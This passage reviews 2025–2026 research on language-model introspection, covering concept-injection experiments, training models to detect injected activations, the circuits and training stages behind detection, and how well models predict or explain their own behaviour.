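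The prompt also strongly affects how often a model reports its internal states. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported 0.3% of the injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of it, which faded in the last layers.

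### Training on injections

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B to detect and name injected concepts, an ability Lindsey had only tested. DeepSeek-7B is a chat model rather than one of DeepSeek's reasoning models. Fonseca Rivera injected one of 40 concepts at the last token of the prompt and fine-tuned the model to write "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. An equal number of examples had no injection and trained the model to deny detecting an injected thought.

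After training, correct identification of injected concepts rose from 0.4% to 85%, with no false alarms in 60 trials. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the first covers all injection strengths, while the second covers only the most favourable strength, where the model identified 17 of 20 new concepts. Across all strengths, the trained model identified 70% of the new concepts. The 0.4% also understates the original model's ability, because that model usually refused to answer, saying that an AI cannot detect thoughts.

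The trained model detects a change in its activations, since the prompt is the same whether it answers "I detect" or "I do not detect". It also succeeds with new concepts, so it cannot be relying on a memorised list. Fonseca Rivera describes this as a learned skill of translating activation patterns into words and does not claim that the model is aware of its own state.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that yes-or-no questions can be useless for testing introspection in small models. Injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to say yes even to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the shift on unrelated questions had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift on the introspection question. Lindsey had checked for this bias in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and did not find it.

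They therefore used a task in which a general bias towards "yes" cannot help. The model reads ten numbered sentences while the experimenters inject a vector into one of them, and it must give that sentence's number. Training rewards only the correct number. To test transfer, they injected vectors into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger, a question it had not been trained on. The table gives averages over many layers and strengths for one version of the training.

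| Accuracy, % | Finding the sentence: before | After | Comparing strengths: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 9.6 | 60.6 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama, 3B | 14.4 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama, 8B | 16.8 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The 1-billion-weight model clearly learned the task, but the transfer is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a rise from 30.2% to 52.2% on the second task, but 52.2% is barely better than guessing, and both results come from another version of the training, in which the model also learned to name the concept. At the best layer and strengths, however, the small model's accuracy in comparing strengths rose from 49.9% to 100%.

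### How hard the task is

Finding the altered sentence may require less self-knowledge than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used nine sentences and the open model OLMo 3, whose developers have released copies from many stages of training. They injected vectors four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer, then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe, which read the activations at the end of the prompt.

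| OLMo 3 32B, accuracy in % | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Finished base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 | 11.1 |

The probe was right 37.2% of the time even when the model had random weights. Attention carries traces of a large disturbance to later tokens whether or not the model has learned anything. To give the right number, the model only has to learn to connect that trace with a label, which the base model did without any training on introspection. But its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the injection was at layer 6, so testing a single setting reveals little about how general the ability is.

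The same concern applies to the training experiments. An injected vector is a large, artificial disturbance, but a wrong step in a proof may leave no such trace, because a model that has misunderstood the problem can still have normal-looking activations. None of these experiments tests whether a model trained on injections can also detect its own reasoning errors.

### The circuit and when it arises

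In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. By default, a group of "gate" features in the later layers pushes the model to answer "No". An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers. Each responds weakly to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

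When Macar and colleagues reset 200 gate features to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%, when they began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought. Detecting an injected concept and identifying it therefore seem to depend on largely different mechanisms.

The gates' response to injections was much weaker in the base model, which reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. To find when detection appears in training, Macar and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages. The base model and the copy after supervised fine-tuning could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to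 make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

Macar and colleagues then ran their own training on the copy that had been through SFT. After DPO, the model claimed to detect something 14.4 percentage points more often when there was an injection than when there was none. After SFT on the preferred responses alone, it claimed this 13.5 points less often with an injection than without one. Shuffling the preference labels removed almost all of DPO's benefit. The comparison between preferred and rejected responses seems to matter, but it is not clear why, since the pairs were ordinary preference data and every subject area worked to some extent.

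This appears to conflict with the result from Rubin and colleagues, whose base model located injections very well, but the tasks are different. A model told that a sentence has been altered only has to pick the most likely one, whereas a model answering a yes-or-no question must also decide how much disturbance is enough for a "Yes". DPO may mainly teach the model to answer "No" unless the evidence is strong. That would fit the role of the gates, but neither study tested it directly.

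Chat training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Training a single vector to add to the activations raised detection by 75 points on new concepts without false alarms. The same layers remained important, so this training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Part of Fonseca Rivera's gain could have the same explanation, since the untrained model often refused.

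Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar separation of roles among attention heads. The models had to identify which of ten tokens had received an injection, or answer "none". In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, a group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the later heads to a different token, the model tended to report that token's position instead.

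Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much, and the largest effects came from an MLP. Both results can be right, because Zou and colleagues selected their 32 heads as a group and used a task that depends on position. Random vectors of the same length did not work in their task, so the size of the disturbance does not fully explain the result. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage to a model's computation.

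### Predicting and explaining one's own behaviour

People usually want a model to report more than an artificial injection. They might ask how likely it is to make a mistake or why it gave an answer. A model may answer such questions well from general knowledge of AI systems. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites a case where a model inferred its sampling temperature from its own text, but another model given the same text did just as well.

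Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this comparison to test nine kinds of behaviour. One was how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, measured separately for each school or university subject. They asked models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

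| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

The last two rows weaken the case for reading 0.24 as modest self-knowledge. The last row averages several predictions, which removes some of the noise, but the third row uses single predictions and still does as well, on average, as the model's predictions about itself. On some tests, all the models found the same subjects hard, so there was little individual behaviour to predict. The models differed widely on two tests of agents, and there asking a model about itself worked better than asking it about AI agents in general (0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02).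 But other models' predictions about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so this is still weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

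Under some conditions, training can nevertheless make a model's explanations track its current behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The target explanations were based on the model's behaviour before training and stayed fixed throughout. A KL penalty kept the model's answers close to the original ones, though some still changed.

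The trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions where the old explanation no longer fitted, compared with 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. When trained without the penalty, the model gave explanations that fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between pairs of hint questions. Swaps that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

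This is better evidence of self-knowledge than an accurate prediction, because the explanation seems to draw on the same computation as the answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes such shared computation as a general test. But Guo and colleagues trained the model on narrow questions about one input at a time, which may be why they succeeded where Blandfort and Pawar found little. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models can have special access to their own states in certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

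### The gap between reflection training and introspection

Developers can train a model to detect some changes in its activations, but nobody has shown that ordinary self-reflection fine-tuning teaches this ability. This training does little to encourage it. An SFT example contains the error and the correction in plain text, and a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model found its mistake by reading the trace or by detecting doubt in its activations. The OLMo result also does not support the idea that detection is a by-product of SFT or reinforcement learning, since detection appeared with DPO, which came after SFT and before reinforcement learning.

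Reflection can still depend on internal states. When Cheng and colleagues used steering to lower a model's confidence, it became more likely to write "wait" after the same candidate answer. This shows that the model's confidence influences what it writes, much as injecting the concept of bread can make a model write about bread. It does not show that the model can detect the change in its confidence or report it accurately.

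Researchers could test this by running concept injection on a base model, on copies trained to reflect, and on a copy trained on equally long solutions without reflection. They would need to include trials without injections and use tasks that a model cannot solve just by favouring "yes". It is just as uncertain whether introspection training improves self-correction. When Hahami and colleagues checked for harm to general abilities, they found that the 1-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7% after introspection training, but they did not test whether the model had become better at correcting its own reasoning.
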